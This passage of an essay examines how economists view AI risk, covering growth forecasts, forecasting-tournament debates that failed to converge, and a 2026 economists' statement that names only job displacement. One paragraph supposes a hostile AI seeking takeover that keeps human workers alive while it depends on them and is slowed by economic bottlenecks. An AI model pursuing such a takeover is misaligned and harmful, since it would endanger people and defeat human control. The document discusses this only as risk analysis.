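Bottlenecks make the potential losses much larger than the gains. Software takes up about 2% of spending, so making it free would raise output by 2%. If AI-driven attacks instead made working software ten times as expensive, what used to cost 100 would cost 118 (98 for everything else plus 20 for software), and output would fall by about 15%. If software became a hundred times as expensive, the total would be 298, and output would fall by two-thirds. Jones's comparison of the economy with a chain rests on this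 arithmetic.

Nuclear weapons have enormous power to destroy but have had little effect on economic growth. The United States and the Soviet Union built enough of them to ruin both countries during decades of fairly ordinary growth. A forecaster in 1945 who had correctly predicted that growth would stay within its historical range would have learned nothing about the danger.

A low growth forecast is good news about safety only if it rests on doubts about what AI can do. Acemoglu's did, at least when he made it, because he thought AI would affect few tasks and save modest amounts on them. The economists in the survey mostly doubt that the economy will adopt AI quickly. They give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but expect factories, offices and laws to adapt slowly. Moll and Imas are even more optimistic about AI's abilities. They expect the economy to be slow to use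 very capable AI, which is the kind that people who fear catastrophe worry about.

Bottlenecks could give people some protection from a hostile AI. An AI that needed power stations, chip factories and robots would face the same delays as everybody else, and it would have a reason to keep human workers alive while it still depended on them. If Moll and Imas are right about how long automation will take, a takeover that requires an automated economy is probably decades away. Their argument does not apply to an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid, since neither requires an automated economy.

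Low growth forecasts also weaken the case for accepting the danger. In the survey, rapid AI progress adds one percentage point to the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s. Under the stopping rule in *The A.I. Dilemma*, that would justify a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 600.

### Debates that changed few minds

Forecasts and models have not settled the matter, so having people argue until they agree might help. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022. According to Asterisk, it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts about dozens of possible futures, including the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster answered 5% and the median AI expert 25%.

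The institute then encouraged both groups to explain their reasoning clearly, shared the explanations, and rewarded people who accurately predicted the other group's answers, which is hard to do without understanding that group's best arguments. At the end, the AI experts' estimate was still 25%, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. The experts' estimate was now ten times the superforecasters', up from five times.

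Perhaps people in the first study had too many questions to think hard about any one of them. So the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI for a second study, on the danger itself. They spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months, and each had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. According to the institute's summary, the worried group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Asterisk reports that the forecasts didn't converge in this study either.

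Few if any of these people took part as economists, so the results apply to economists only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because the superforecasters relied on the same kind of evidence as economists do. In the 2025–26 survey, superforecasters gave historical growth trends as their main reason, and their growth forecasts were close to the economists'.

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak. People start from beliefs formed over a lifetime of experience, almost none of it with AI, and a weak argument shouldn't move them far. The article's author, a self-described sceptic about explosive growth, admits that this is partly circular, since the only proof that an argument is weak may be that it failed to persuade. He supports it by pointing to the models. Jones and Tonetti's, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and business as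 usual under others, so people who already prefer one set of assumptions have no reason to change them.

A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% is giving it odds of about 1 to 830. To reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, she would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. An argument that doubled her odds would be good by most standards, but it would raise her estimate only to 0.24%. An equally strong argument in the other direction would lower someone else's estimate from 20% to 11%, and the two estimates would still differ by a factor of almost 50.

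In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy describes debating explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu in a shared document over several months. They argued about whether AI that could do any mental work would make the economy grow much faster. Clancy, who took the sceptical side, says some mainstream growth models imply that it would. Asterisk published the debate in 2023 and reported in August 2026 that people were still having it with the same arguments.

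That explains people's responses to arguments better than their responses to events. In 2022, nobody in either group had seen an AI system attack a real company's computers, so the two sides had little to discuss except analogies and models. The experiments show that a few months of careful discussion seldom persuades people about a distant and unfamiliar risk, but they didn't test how the same people would respond to a serious incident.

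### What economists have signed

Public statements include more of the profession's famous names than any survey does. The most prominent is "We Must Act Now", which Korinek, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Cunningham organised and released on 13 July 2026. It launched with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Most signatories were economists, but they also included computer scientists and, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

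The 88-word statement begins with the possibility that AI will become "radically more powerful" within ten years and bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. According to Forbes (2026), it then mentions risks "including large-scale job displacement", as well as large gains in living standards. It ends with a call for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

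So the only danger it names is the loss of jobs. It contains nothing about extinction, loss of control or attacks that use AI. The word "including" leaves room for other risks, and a signatory could privately fear any of them. Compared with other collective statements about AI, the omission stands out:

| Statement | Date | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement signed by Hinton and Bengio | May 2023 | Extinction |
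| Call for "red lines" | September 2025 | Engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, loss of control |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | October 2025 | Extinction, economic upheaval, threats to civil liberties |
| "We Must Act Now" | July 2026 | Large-scale job displacement |

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that more than 200 signatories, ten of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI development must not cross. They cited both a physical danger, engineered pandemics, and an economic one, mass unemployment.

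Leaving catastrophe out probably made "We Must Act Now" easier to sign. Its supporters include Cowen, who doubts that AI will destroy the world; Acemoglu, who wants AI to serve workers; and Korinek, who expects AI to transform the economy. A sentence about extinction might have deterred many signatories. It would also have taken economists beyond their expertise, which covers unemployment but not whether a machine will obey its makers. The 200 signatures are evidence that economists now take transformative AI seriously, but not much evidence of how seriously they take catastrophic risk.

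Even on the economy, signatories committed to less than the headlines suggested, because the statement covers only what AI "may" and "could" do. An economist who puts the chance of rapid progress at 14% and expects growth of 2.5% a year could sign without contradiction, since a 14% chance of something larger than the Industrial Revolution is enough reason to prepare. Korinek described the mood similarly for Fortune's report on the launch, saying "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg 2026).

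Smaller polls show the same uncertainty. A month before the statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists what AI would do to the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, the newsletter Platformer reported. All of these answers are compatible with the large-scale displacement in the statement, since millions of people can lose their jobs while others find new ones.

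The University of Chicago's Clark Center runs the best-known standing panel of leading American economists, who vote on short claims about policy and the economy. In 2025 it asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, the economists broadly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were very uncertain about how much.

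The centre returned to AI in a September 2026 column, in which "AI risks" mainly meant the danger that shares in AI companies were overvalued. Economists have good reason to study that danger, since a crash could cause a recession, but it is different from catastrophic risk. Shares are overvalued if AI will earn less than investors hope, while people who fear a catastrophe mostly fear that AI will be too capable.
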